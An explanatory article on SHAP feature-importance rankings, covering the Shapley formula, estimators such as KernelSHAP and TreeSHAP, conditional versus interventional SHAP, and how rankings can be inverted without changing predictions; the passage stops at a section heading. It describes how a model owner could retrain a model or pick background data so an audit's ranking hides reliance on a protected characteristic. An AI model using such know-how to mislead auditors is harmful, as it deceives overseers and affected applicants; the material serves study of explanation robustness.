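# How white-box attacks invert SHAP feature-importance rankings

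## What does a SHAP ranking say, and what does a white-box attacker know?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a machine learning model's prediction, such as a credit score or an estimated risk of death, by dividing it among the model's features. Features are the model's inputs, such as income or blood pressure. Each feature's share is a number called its SHAP value, and a SHAP ranking sorts the features from the largest absolute SHAP value to the smallest. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, and it has become one of the most common ways to explain models that are too complex to read directly.

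Developers use SHAP rankings to debug models, and companies use them to justify decisions. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, link part of the demand for explanations to the "right to explanation" in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and to the adverse action notices of the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which give rejected applicants the lender's reasons. Readers usually take the top-ranked feature as the main reason for a decision. But someone who knows the system well, or controls part of it, can sometimes change the order without changing the decision. In a rank inversion, a feature moves above one that previously outranked it. In the worst case, the feature that ends up first has no influence on the model's real decisions.

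### Features as players

Lloyd Shapley proposed the Shapley value in the early 1950s as a way to share the proceeds of a joint venture. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work that day. An employee's fair pay is the rise in profit when she joins the colleagues already there, averaged over all the groups she could join. SHAP treats the features as the employees and the prediction as the profit.

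The analogy is incomplete because a company can operate with half its staff, but a model that expects an income and an age gives no output for an income alone. SHAP therefore needs a rule for assigning an output when some features are unknown.

SHAP explains the prediction f(x) that a model f with d features makes for an input x. A coalition S is a subset of the features, held at their values in x. The value function v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. SHAP fills in the other features from background data, which is often a sample of the training data. For each background record, it combines the known values from x with the record's values for the remaining features and runs the model on this hybrid input. It then averages the outputs over all background records. (This is interventional SHAP, which replaces the missing features independently of the known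 ones; conditional SHAP fills them in from their distribution given the known ones.) The value v(S) is the average prediction for the background data when no features are known, and f(x) when all of them are.

### The Shapley formula

Once v is fixed, the SHAP value of feature i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all features and |S| the number of features in S. The square bracket is the marginal contribution of feature i: how far the expected output moves when i joins the coalition S.

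The fraction is the probability that, if the features are revealed one at a time in random order, those revealed before i are exactly the members of S. There are d! possible orders. In |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! of them, the members of S come first in any order, then i, then the remaining features in any order. Dividing that count by d! gives the weight. With three features, the empty coalition has weight 1/3, each of the two coalitions with one member has 1/6, and the coalition with both other features has 1/3. Every coalition size carries the same total weight, so a feature's effect when almost no other features are known counts as much as its effect when almost all of them are.

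The values from this formula have four properties. Efficiency means that they sum to the prediction minus the average background prediction. Symmetry means that two features receive the same value if they make the same contribution to every coalition containing neither of them. Linearity means that if one value function is a weighted sum of two others, its SHAP values are the same weighted sum of theirs. Software can therefore explain an ensemble of decision trees one tree at a time and add up the results. The null-player property means that a feature that never changes v when it joins a coalition receives a value of zero.

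Shapley proved that no other formula has all four properties. Lundberg and Lee derive the same formula from a slightly different list of properties, including consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, the feature's SHAP value must not fall.

This uniqueness result is a large part of SHAP's appeal, but it only singles out one way to divide a given v, not v itself. Chen and colleagues warn against confusing properties that hold relative to the value function with properties that hold relative to the model. For example, the null-player property guarantees a feature a zero only if the feature changes nothing on any of the hybrid inputs that go into v, so a feature that changes nothing for the people the model really scores can still get a nonzero value.

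### A worked example

Let the model be f = 3a + b + 2ab, where the features a and b are each 0 or 1. The input to explain is (1,1), and the background data are a single record, (0,0), called a baseline.

| Coalition | Hybrid input (a, b) | v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| no feature | (0,0) | 0 |
| a | (1,0) | 3 |
| b | (0,1) | 1 |
| a and b | (1,1) | 6 |

Two features can be added in two orders. If a comes first, it raises the output from 0 to 3, and b then raises it from 3 to 6, so each contributes 3. If b comes first, it contributes 1 and a contributes the remaining 5. The average for a is (3 + 5)/2 = 4 and for b it is (3 + 1)/2 = 2, so a ranks first. The two values sum to 6, the prediction minus the baseline prediction of 0, as efficiency requires.

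The same numbers follow from the terms of the model. The 3 comes from a alone and the 1 from b alone. The 2 appears only when both features are 1, and SHAP splits it evenly, so a gets 3 + 1 = 4 and b gets 1 + 1 = 2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sketches the uniqueness proof along these lines. Any value function is a sum of elementary games, in each of which a fixed group of players produces a payoff only when all its members are present. In each game, players outside the group get nothing by the null-player property, and members get equal shares by symmetry and efficiency. By linearity, each player's total is the sum of its shares across the games.

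Adding a second background record, (0,1), for which the model outputs 1, changes the SHAP values. Against that record alone, they are 5 for a and 0 for b, since b has the same value in the record as in the input. Against both records together, they are the averages, 4.5 for a and 1 for b. These sum to 5.5, which is the prediction of 6 minus the new average background prediction of 0.5. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) proves that, in general, SHAP values for a set of background records are the mean of the SHAP values for each record alone.

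### Local and global rankings

The order "a, then b" for the input (1,1) is a local ranking, meaning that it concerns one prediction. It uses absolute SHAP values, so a feature that lowers a score by 4 ranks above one that raises it by 2, and the order does not show whether either feature raised or lowered the score.

A global SHAP ranking is usually made by computing the SHAP values for every record in a dataset, dropping the signs, and averaging for each feature. If the signs were kept, a feature that helps half the applicants and hurts the other half equally would average to zero. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) uses a sum instead of an average, which produces the same order. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) builds global summaries of this kind from local explanations for medical models,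 including a mortality model fitted to 14,407 people and 79 features.

Local and global rankings can disagree without any manipulation. Suppose the model above, with baseline (0,0), is applied to one record (1,1) and three records (0,1). The SHAP values are 4 for a and 2 for b in the first record, and 0 for a and 1 for b in each of the others. The mean absolute value is 1 for a and 1.25 for b, so b ranks first globally, although a ranks first for the person with the record (1,1). Because the global ranking averages over records, an attacker who changes one person's input can reorder that person's local ranking but barely moves a global average over thousands of records. Changing the model or the background data can change all the local rankings and the global ranking at once.

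Either ranking shows how far each feature moved the model's output from its average over the background data. This movement is measured largely on hybrid inputs that need not resemble any real record. The ranking describes the model, and Sarpong and Commey point out that attributions become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose, which authors rarely state.

### How software computes the values

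The formula requires v for every coalition, and d features form 2^d coalitions. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit for exact calculation at about 20 features, which form more than a million coalitions. In practice, software either estimates SHAP values from a sample of coalitions or uses the structure of a particular type of model.

KernelSHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's original paper, turns the problem into a regression. It samples coalitions, computes v for each by running the model on hybrid inputs, and fits an additive formula in which each known feature adds a fixed amount. The fit gives the most weight to very small and very large coalitions, and it must match v exactly for the empty and the full coalition. With those weights, a regression over all coalitions returns exactly the Shapley values. In the worked example, the two amounts must sum to 6 and should be as close as possible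 to 3 and 1. Since 3 and 1 sum to only 4, the equal weights split the missing 2 evenly, which again gives 4 and 2. KernelSHAP needs only the model's outputs, so it works on any model and uses no gradients. When it samples coalitions, its results vary somewhat from run to run.

TreeSHAP works on decision trees and tree ensembles, using their splits and leaves to avoid listing coalitions. It doesn't use gradients, which are zero almost everywhere because a tree's output moves in steps. One version takes background data and, as Chen and colleagues explain, computes interventional SHAP values exactly. The other, which goes back to *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018), needs no separate background data. Where a split uses an unknown feature, it follows both branches in proportion to the number of training records that went each way. Chen and colleagues class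 this version as a biased estimate of conditional SHAP. On moderately sized models, TreeSHAP is several orders of magnitude faster than general-purpose sampling, which Lundberg and colleagues calculated would have taken almost two days of processor time to explain their kidney-disease data with low variance.

DeepSHAP explains neural networks and builds on an earlier method, DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation for the explained input with its activation for a reference input and passes the differences back through the network, layer by layer, using multipliers. According to *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025), one backward pass per background record is enough. Chen and colleagues classify the result as a biased approximation of interventional SHAP, because the rules for single layers do not combine exactly into the Shapley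 values of the whole network. The multipliers are used like gradients but are not ordinary derivatives, and computing them requires the network's internals.

GradientSHAP, also for models with usable derivatives, does need ordinary gradients. It draws a background record b and a random point on the straight line from b to x, takes the gradient of the model there, multiplies it by the difference between x and b, and averages over many draws:

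$$\phi_i=\mathbb{E}_{b,\alpha}\left[(x_i-b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(b+\alpha(x-b)\bigr)\right],\qquad \alpha \text{ uniform between 0 and 1}$$

The construction is expected gradients, from *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019), and it keeps the efficiency property. In the worked example, the line runs through the points (α, α). Along it, the slope in a is 3 + 2α, which averages 4, and the slope in b is 1 + 2α, which averages 2.

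That agreement with the Shapley formula does not hold for every model. If we replace the term 2ab with 2ab², all four coalition values stay the same, so the exact SHAP values are still 4 and 2, but the averaged slopes become about 3.67 and 2.33. The slopes change because GradientSHAP evaluates the model at points between the baseline and the input, such as (0.5, 0.5), which the Shapley formula does not use. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) adds that GradientSHAP puts random noise on the input and relies on the model being roughly linear between baseline and input. A neural network's SHAP values can therefore differ somewhat depending on the estimator, and anyone who sets out to alter a ranking has to know which estimator the other side will run.

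### Reading, changing and choosing

White-box access means knowing a model's structure and parameters, which is enough to compute its output on any input and its gradients where they exist. This access alone does not let an attacker alter anything. But the literature on attacks against explanations covers attackers with different powers: some can only read the parameters, some can change the model, and some can choose the background data.

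An outsider can have read access to a model if the developer publishes the weights or an employee leaks them. An attacker may also rebuild the model from its answers. Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations, show that this can take very few queries when a service returns explanations along with its predictions. For a linear model, a single query that returns the gradient reveals all the weights. In one experiment they review, a copy of a digit-recognition network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Oksuz and colleagues record what an attacker knows about the model separately from what the service's interface discloses, because a company can keep its parameters secret and still return gradients that are nearly as useful.

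Such an outsider can normally alter only their own input, such as the form they fill in or the image they upload. Baniecki and Biecek describe how an attacker with access to the model can use differentiation to find small input changes that shift the explanation but barely change the prediction. They also note later methods that work without access to the model, so keeping the parameters secret does not fully protect against these attacks. SHAP values also depend on the background data, so an outsider who knows all the parameters but has not seen those records can only estimate the ranking that the company will compute.

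Ordinarily, only a model's owner, meaning whoever trains, stores and deploys it, can change it. The owner can also read the parameters and may have the stronger motive, for instance if a lender's model relies on a characteristic that the law forbids it to use. An outsider may be able to change the model by influencing its training. Baniecki and Biecek mention outsourced training, where a contractor could leave a hidden response to a trigger pattern in the model, and the poisoning of training data.

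Whoever runs the explainer chooses the background data. This is often the owner again, who issues the explanation with the decision or gives an auditor a sample of records. The owner loses this power if the auditor can draw the records independently. An applicant does not have it. Using this power takes less technical skill than using the other two, since it doesn't require changing the model or computing a gradient. Baniecki and Biecek list biased sampling of the data among the common attacks.

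When researchers retrain a classifier until its SHAP ranking looks harmless, they show what a dishonest owner could do, but not that a loan applicant could do the same, even with a complete copy of the weights.

Rank inversion differs from "Shapley-value inversion", which in the privacy literature means reconstructing a person's private inputs from their explanation. For a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the background mean, so anyone who has the SHAP value and knows the coefficient and the mean can solve for the person's value, provided the coefficient is not zero. Oksuz and colleagues report a result by Toma and Kikuchi that the inputs of a linear regression can be recovered exactly in this setting, and experiments in which Luo and colleagues approximately recovered customers' features from commercial services run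 by Google, Microsoft and IBM. These attacks extract private inputs from a correct explanation. Oksuz and colleagues exclude attacks that only manipulate an explanation, and rank inversion is one of these because it aims to produce a misleading order of features and need not reveal private data.

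## When does SHAP credit a feature that causes nothing, even without an attacker?

SHAP can give the top rank to a feature that causes nothing, even when nobody has tampered with the model, the input or the background data. Often the reader has confused one kind of importance with another. But in some cases, even exact Shapley values produce a ranking that few people would accept as an explanation.

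### Three claims that readers confuse

Suppose a hospital's model estimates the risk of lung cancer, and "carries a lighter" is near the top of its SHAP ranking. A reader might conclude that lighters cause cancer, that the model uses the lighter column, or that the column helps predict the model's output.

Lighters do not cause cancer. Whether the model uses the lighter column is a separate question, which a tester can answer by changing that entry, leaving the rest of the record alone and running the model again. Even if the model used only the number of cigarettes smoked per day, the lighter column would be correlated with the estimated risk and would help someone guess it, because smokers tend to carry lighters.

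One claim can be true while the others are false. A model can use the lighter column to predict lung cancer even though lighters do not cause it. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, but a model cannot use asbestos exposure if it has no column for it.

Interventional SHAP measures how the model uses a feature, and conditional SHAP measures how much the feature helps to predict the model's output. Neither measures causes in the world. Users often miss these distinctions. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) cites a study in which many data scientists did not accurately understand what SHAP computes but still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

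### A model that ignores its top-ranked feature

Suppose a model f takes two features, a and b, and always returns a. Both features follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and their correlation is 0.8. The record to explain has a = 1 and b = 2. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.

| Coalition | v(S), interventional | v(S), conditional |
|---|---|---|
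| no feature | 0 | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 |
| b | 0 | 1.6 |
| a and b | 1 | 1 |

The two forms disagree only when b alone is known. Interventional SHAP then draws a from the background data regardless of b, so the average output is 0. Conditional SHAP averages only over records with b = 2, where the mean of a is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, which is also the expected output.

Under interventional SHAP, a adds 1 in either order and b adds nothing, so the SHAP values are 1 and 0. Under conditional SHAP, if a comes first, it adds 1 and b adds nothing. If b comes first, it adds 1.6, and a then contributes −0.6 by lowering the expected output from 1.6 to 1. Averaging over the two orders gives 0.2 for a and 0.8 for b, so the feature that the model ignores ranks first.

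In this example, conditional SHAP always credits b with 0.4 times b's value and a with the rest of the prediction. As a result, b outranks a in about 30% of records drawn at random from the distribution. However, a still ranks first globally, with a mean absolute SHAP value of about 0.58 against 0.32 for b.

### Which values should replace the missing ones?

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation. That expectation is hard to compute, so their KernelSHAP software approximated it with the interventional form, which they justified by assuming that the features are independent. Other researchers then tried to improve on this approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argued instead that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional form.

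Their argument separates a person's real characteristics from the numbers that someone enters into the program. In the world, smoking may cause lighter-carrying, or a third factor may cause both. Inside the computer, the only causal relation is that the entries determine the output. To measure the effect of some entries, we set them by hand and let the others vary as they usually do. Judea Pearl's notation for causal inference writes such an intervention as "do":

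$$\mathbb{E}[Y\mid do(X_S=x_S)]=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

Here Y is the program's output and X with the barred S is the set of features outside the coalition. The right-hand side is the value function of interventional SHAP. It does not condition on the known features, because typing a 2 into the field for b does not change the field for a.

Janzing and colleagues illustrate conditional SHAP with a model f = x₁ whose two binary features are always equal in the data. For the record (1,1), conditional SHAP gives each feature 1/4, although the model never uses the second. The null-player property does not prevent this, because the second feature changes v. But they argue that someone who wants to understand a program cares about whether f depends on the feature.

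They also tested both forms of SHAP on linear models, defining a feature's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the mean. In one test, they chose four features at random from a dataset of 10,299 smartphone recordings of human activity and trained a linear model to predict one of them from the other three. Interventional SHAP came closer to the true contributions. This result was almost guaranteed, because for a linear model the true contribution defined this way is exactly the interventional SHAP value. The experiment therefore shows how far conditional SHAP departs from that standard, without testing whether the standard is right.

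The same formula shows that a model can use a feature that SHAP ranks low. If an applicant's income is exactly average, income gets a SHAP value of zero, however large its coefficient. Janzing and colleagues find this reasonable because an average value cannot explain why a prediction differs from the average.

#### Faults on both sides

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between conditional and interventional SHAP a catch-22. Conditional SHAP can reveal that a lender's model uses an applicant's neighbourhood as a stand-in for ethnicity, even if the model does not take ethnicity as an input. Interventional SHAP gives ethnicity a value of zero in this case, because changing it does not change the model's output. But exact conditional values require a separate distribution for every coalition, or 2^d distributions for d features, and errors in modelling them affect the explanation. TreeSHAP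 without separate background data avoids this modelling, but it gives zero to any feature that no tree splits on, even one that would help predict the output.

Conditional SHAP also depends on which columns the analyst includes. Suppose a model is f = A + B, with independent features of mean 0, and a record has A = 3 and B = 4. The SHAP values are 3 and 4, so B ranks first. If the analyst adds a column C that copies B in every record but that the model ignores, B and C split the credit. SHAP averages over the orders in which features can be added, and whichever of B and C is added first receives the full 4 while the other receives nothing, so each averages 2. A still has 3 and now ranks first, although the model and its prediction haven't changed. Kumar and colleagues derive the general formulas for such copies and apply them to fairness audits. If B is a protected characteristic and C is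 an innocuous feature that matches it perfectly, an auditor who includes C and one who doesn't will report different SHAP values for the same model.

Interventional SHAP has a different weakness, which Kumar and colleagues illustrate with a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. A real record could be (2, 3, 6), but for the coalition of the first two features, a hybrid input might be (2, 3, −1). The model was never trained on records like this, so its output there may not be sensible, but that output still affects the SHAP values. An attacker can shape such outputs deliberately, but even without an attacker they depend on how the model happens to extrapolate. Conditional SHAP avoids impossible records if its distributions are accurate, which is also why it can serve as a defence.

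Some problems remain even when all features are independent and the two forms agree. Suppose a model multiplies three such features, each with mean 0. The expected output is 0 until all three values are known, so SHAP splits the prediction equally among the features. For the record (100, 1, 0.1), the prediction is 10 and each feature gets a third of the credit, so they tie in the ranking even though the first value is a thousand times the last.

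A high SHAP value also does not show how the output would change if the feature changed. Kumar and colleagues give the example f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so x receives a SHAP value of 2. Someone who sees this value might try to raise x further, but the output is already at its maximum, so any change in x lowers it.

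Interventional SHAP is better for finding out what a program does with its inputs, provided that the hybrid inputs are not too far from reality. An auditor needs something like conditional SHAP to find out whether a score carries information about a characteristic that the model never sees. If a report gives only "SHAP values", readers can't tell which of these purposes the values suit.

### What a causal graph adds

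Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, agree with Janzing and colleagues that SHAP should use interventions, but they intervene on the real features instead of the model's inputs. If season affects temperature, setting the season to winter also makes low temperatures more likely. Their value function is the model's expected output after such an intervention. Computing it requires a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which others.

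"Causal Shapley Values" illustrates this with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature, which depends on the season. The temperature is 13 °C on both an autumn day and a winter day. Interventional SHAP gives the same explanation for both days, even though 13 °C is cold for autumn and warm for winter. It gives the season no credit because the season is not an input to the model. Causal Shapley values split each feature's contribution into a direct effect on the prediction and an indirect effect through other features. The season has only an indirect effect, through the temperature.

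Applying their results to the model f = a, with a = 1, b = 2 and a correlation of 0.8, gives the following SHAP values:

| Relation between a and b in the world | Interventional (a, b) | Conditional (a, b) | Causal (a, b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b affects a | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |
| a affects b | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 0 |
| a third factor affects both | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1, 0 |
| a and b affect each other | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 |

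All four cases have the same correlation, and only the causal version distinguishes them. It does so using a causal graph drawn by the analyst, which is in neither the model nor the data. Feature b ranks first if the analyst draws the arrow from b to a, but gets no credit if the arrow is reversed. The owner of a disputed model can therefore influence the ranking if they also supply the graph.

Asymmetric Shapley values, a related proposal by Frye and colleagues, are even more sensitive to such assumptions. They consider only orders in which causes come before their effects. When b affects a, combining them with the causal value function gives b 1.6 and a −0.6, since b always comes first. Heskes and colleagues show that adding an arrow to the causal graph can change these values even if the effect it represents is zero. Their example is a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two binary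 features is 1. If the features are independent and equally likely to be 0 or 1, each receives 1/4 when the output is 1. If the analyst then declares that the first feature precedes the second, with a causal effect of zero, the asymmetric values are 0 for the first and 1/2 for the second.

Causal Shapley values still describe effects on the model's prediction. If the hospital's model uses the lighter column, that column can receive credit even when the causal graph is correct, although taking away people's lighters would not reduce their cancer risk.

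### An irrelevant feature in first place

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva make a more basic objection, that irrelevant features can rank first even without feature dependence or sampling error. They assume that every combination of feature values is equally likely, which makes the features independent, so interventional and conditional SHAP agree. They also compute the Shapley values exactly.

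Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, use logic to define relevance. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is an abductive explanation if removing any feature would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, and irrelevant otherwise. Relevance is defined separately for each prediction, so a feature can be irrelevant for one applicant and relevant for another.

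*Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) gives a decision tree with four binary features that outputs 1 for only three of the 16 possible inputs: 0001, 0010 and 0100. We can picture it as a burglar alarm. The first feature is a switch, where 0 means "armed", and the other three are sensors, where 1 means "triggered". The alarm sounds only if it is armed and exactly one sensor is triggered. The input to explain is 0000, where the alarm is armed but no sensor is triggered, so the output is 0 and the alarm stays silent.

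When all three sensors are quiet, the alarm stays silent whether or not it is armed. Changing any one sensor sets it off, so all three are needed and together they form the only abductive explanation. The switch is not part of that explanation, so it is irrelevant, and changing it alone leaves the alarm silent.

To compute the SHAP value of the switch, we compare the chance of an alarm before and after learning that it is armed. This chance depends only on how many sensors are already known to be quiet:

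| Sensors known to be quiet | Chance of an alarm, switch unknown | Chance of an alarm, switch armed | Contribution of the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every coalition size carries the same total weight, so the SHAP value of the switch is the average of the last column, 11/64 or about 0.172. The four SHAP values must sum to 0 − 3/16 by efficiency. The three sensors share the remainder equally, so each gets about −0.120. The irrelevant switch therefore has the largest absolute SHAP value.

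SHAP can also give no credit to a relevant feature. Huang and Marques-Silva describe a function that returns the second feature if the first is 1, and the third feature otherwise. A lender might use such a rule to judge employed applicants by salary and everyone else by savings. For the input (1,1,1), an employed applicant with a good salary and good savings, employment status receives a SHAP value of exactly zero. It is still relevant, because being employed with a good salary is sufficient for approval.

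#### How common is this?

To measure how often such errors occur, Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features at each of their 16 inputs. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranks first for at least one input, but this happens in only 1,664 of the roughly 1.05 million combinations of function and input, or 0.16%.

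Trained models gave more varied results. Huang and Marques-Silva trained decision trees on six public datasets with 6 to 10 binary features. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for 3.1% to 59.4% of inputs, depending on the dataset, and for more than half on three datasets. They also compared the exact feature ranking with the SHAP software's ranking, and the two matched completely for only 3.5% of 3,200 inputs. A single swapped pair counted as a mismatch, but for about 70% of the inputs more than four pairs were in the wrong order.

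A follow-up by Huang and Marques-Silva, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023), extends the result beyond small functions. It proves that functions with these errors exist for any number of features above two or three, depending on the error. It does not show how often training produces such functions.

### Did SHAP promise to track relevance?

A defender of SHAP can reply that the method was never meant to measure logical relevance. The alarm switch changes v, so the null-player property does not require its SHAP value to be zero. If one sensor were triggered, disarming the alarm would silence it, so the switch does affect the function's output. Its positive SHAP value correctly reflects that arming the alarm makes a sound more likely. The ranking misleads when it omits the sign and a reader takes the top feature as the reason for the silence.

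Marques-Silva and Huang reject the appeal to signs. They argue that the switch plays no part in producing or ending the silence. In 11.7% of the four-feature functions, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one whose score has the same sign. They also cite an early paper on Shapley explanations, in which Štrumbelj and Kononenko promised that any feature without influence on the prediction would get a contribution of zero. A reader would naturally take that to mean the prediction being explained.

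The defence is mathematically correct, because the examples do not contradict any of the four Shapley properties. When Marques-Silva and Huang call the whole concept "fundamentally flawed", they presuppose that an explanation should identify sufficient reasons. But people who receive a ranking with a decision usually do want to know which facts guaranteed that decision, so for them the alarm is a real counterexample.

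The switch's rank also depends on the assumption that all inputs are equally likely. If the alarm is armed 90% of the time and the sensors behave as before, the switch's SHAP value falls to about 0.03, while each sensor's is about −0.12. The switch drops from first place to last, though it still receives some credit.

Huang and Marques-Silva propose a different measure that scores each feature by how often it appears across all abductive explanations, with more weight for shorter ones. Irrelevant features therefore always receive zero. In the alarm example, the three sensors would tie and the switch would get nothing. The Shapley formula gives the same result if v(S) is 1 when the coalition S guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise. Each sensor then receives 1/3 and the switch 0, so the fault lies in the usual value function, not in how the Shapley formula divides credit.

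Both remedies take a lot of computation. The number of abductive explanations can grow exponentially with the number of features. For one class of logical circuits, the usual exact Shapley values are fast to compute, but deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Huang and Marques-Silva conclude that, for these circuits, no redefined Shapley value could reliably separate relevant features from irrelevant ones and still be fast to compute unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

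### Tests against a known answer

Researchers can also look for misattribution by creating data from a known formula and checking whether the explanation recovers it. Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in the preprint *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* to study what they call explanatory inversion, in which an explanation follows from the model's output instead of showing how the inputs led to it. Explanatory inversion differs from rank inversion because it doesn't require any feature to change places in the ranking.

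In their main experiment on tabular data, two of six features determine the outcome through a nonlinear formula, and the other four are noise. After training, they replaced one noise feature in the test data with values that closely follow the outcome. The models could not have learned this link, so a good explanation should not credit the feature. For images, they added a bright pixel to the corner of every picture in one class. For text, they added a word to most sentences in one class.

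Their inversion score combines two quantities, R for reliance on the output and F for faithfulness to the effects of the features:

$$IS=\sqrt{\frac{R^2+(1-F)^2}{2}}$$

For the tables, they also report alignment, the cosine similarity between the SHAP values and the known importance of the features. It reaches 100% when the two are proportional. The results for SHAP, in percent, were as follows:

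| Data and model | Inversion score, before → after injection | Alignment, before → after injection |
|---|---|---|
| Table, random forest | 24.0 → 38.2 | 88.6 → 83.3 |
| Table, support vector machine | 23.8 → 38.8 | 88.2 → 84.7 |
| Table, neural network | 25.7 → 42.3 | 88.4 → 83.3 |
| Images, convolutional network | 46.4 → 62.8 | not reported |
| Text, small language model | 60.9 → 70.8 | not reported |

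Tan and colleagues also tried a correction that shrinks any attribution that fluctuates when the input changes slightly. With the injected feature present, it raised SHAP's alignment to between 86.3% and 90.1%.

The inversion score is hard to interpret. The main text defines R as a correlation between changes in the SHAP values and changes in the output, but a proof in the appendix uses one minus that correlation, which reverses its meaning. As written, F is a weighted average of changes in the output, so it depends on the units of the prediction. Alignment is easier to interpret, but it fell by only 3.5 to 5.3 percentage points and does not show whether the injected feature overtook either of the two real ones.

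When the outcome was simply the sum of two features, the inversion scores were zero for linear regression, the random forest and the support vector machine, and below 2% for the neural network, with or without the injected feature. This suggests another explanation for the nonlinear results. If a model's output did not depend on a feature at all, interventional SHAP would give that feature zero, however closely it followed the outcome. Six features form only 64 coalitions, so sampling error can be avoided. The models trained on the nonlinear data had probably learned a slight dependence on the noise features, as flexible models often do. In that case, the SHAP values correctly described the models, and the mismatch came from the models not having learned the true formula exactly.

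## Why can the ranking be inverted while the prediction stays the same, and how does this differ from attacking the prediction?

The prediction is only one of the coalition values that SHAP uses. The others include the model's average output for every partial coalition (one that contains some but not all of the features). SHAP computes these averages from hybrid inputs. If the averages change, the ranking can change too, even if the model's output for the real person stays the same.

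### What decides the order of two features

To find out what makes one SHAP value larger than another, we can subtract the Shapley formula for feature j from the one for feature i. Let S be a coalition of s features that contains neither i nor j, and let w(s) be the weight that the formula gives to a coalition of that size. Feature i can join S directly, or it can join after j. Together, these two cases add the following to the SHAP value of i:

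$$w(s)\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]+w(s+1)\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

For j, the expression is the same with i and j exchanged. The terms with v(S) and v(S∪{i,j}) appear in both expressions with the same weight, so they cancel when we subtract. What remains is v(S∪{i}) − v(S∪{j}), multiplied by w(s) + w(s+1). Since w(s) is s!(d − s − 1)!/d!, the two weights add up to s!(d − s − 2)!/(d − 1)!. Summing over all such coalitions gives

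$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-2)!}{(d-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, use an equivalent formula to estimate the value of training data, with data records as the players. Wang and Jia (2023), in *A Note on "Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value"*, note that coalitions containing both players, or neither, contribute nothing to the difference between the two players' Shapley values. The prediction is the value of the full coalition, which contains both features, and the average background prediction is the value of the empty coalition, which contains neither, so both cancel.

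With three features a, b and c, the formula becomes

$$\phi_a-\phi_b=\tfrac12\bigl[v(a)-v(b)\bigr]+\tfrac12\bigl[v(a,c)-v(b,c)\bigr]$$

Four of the eight coalition values have dropped out. In general, half of them do.

The weights add up to 1, so the lead of i over j is the average effect of putting i into a coalition in place of j. The size of the lead is a rough measure of how hard it is to reverse. If i leads by 0.2, the average has to fall by more than 0.2 before j can overtake it, so at least one partial coalition value has to move by more than 0.1. Two nearly tied features can change places after a tiny shift in these values.

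SHAP rankings use absolute values, so when one feature raises the prediction and another lowers it, their order also depends on the sum of their two SHAP values. The prediction and the baseline (the average background prediction) affect that sum, but fixing them does not fix the ranking. Any d numbers that add up to the prediction minus the baseline can be the SHAP values of d features, because a value function in which each feature adds its own number whenever it joins a coalition has exactly those SHAP values. If a prediction is 6 above the baseline, for example, the SHAP values of three features could be 3, 2 and 1, or 1, 2 and 3, or −6, 2 and 10. The only exception is a model with two features whose prediction equals the baseline, because the two SHAP values then cancel and their absolute values tie.

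So the prediction alone does not rule out any ranking. Whether an attacker can reach a particular ranking depends on how far they can move the partial coalition values by changing the model, the input or the background data.

### Exchanging two numbers

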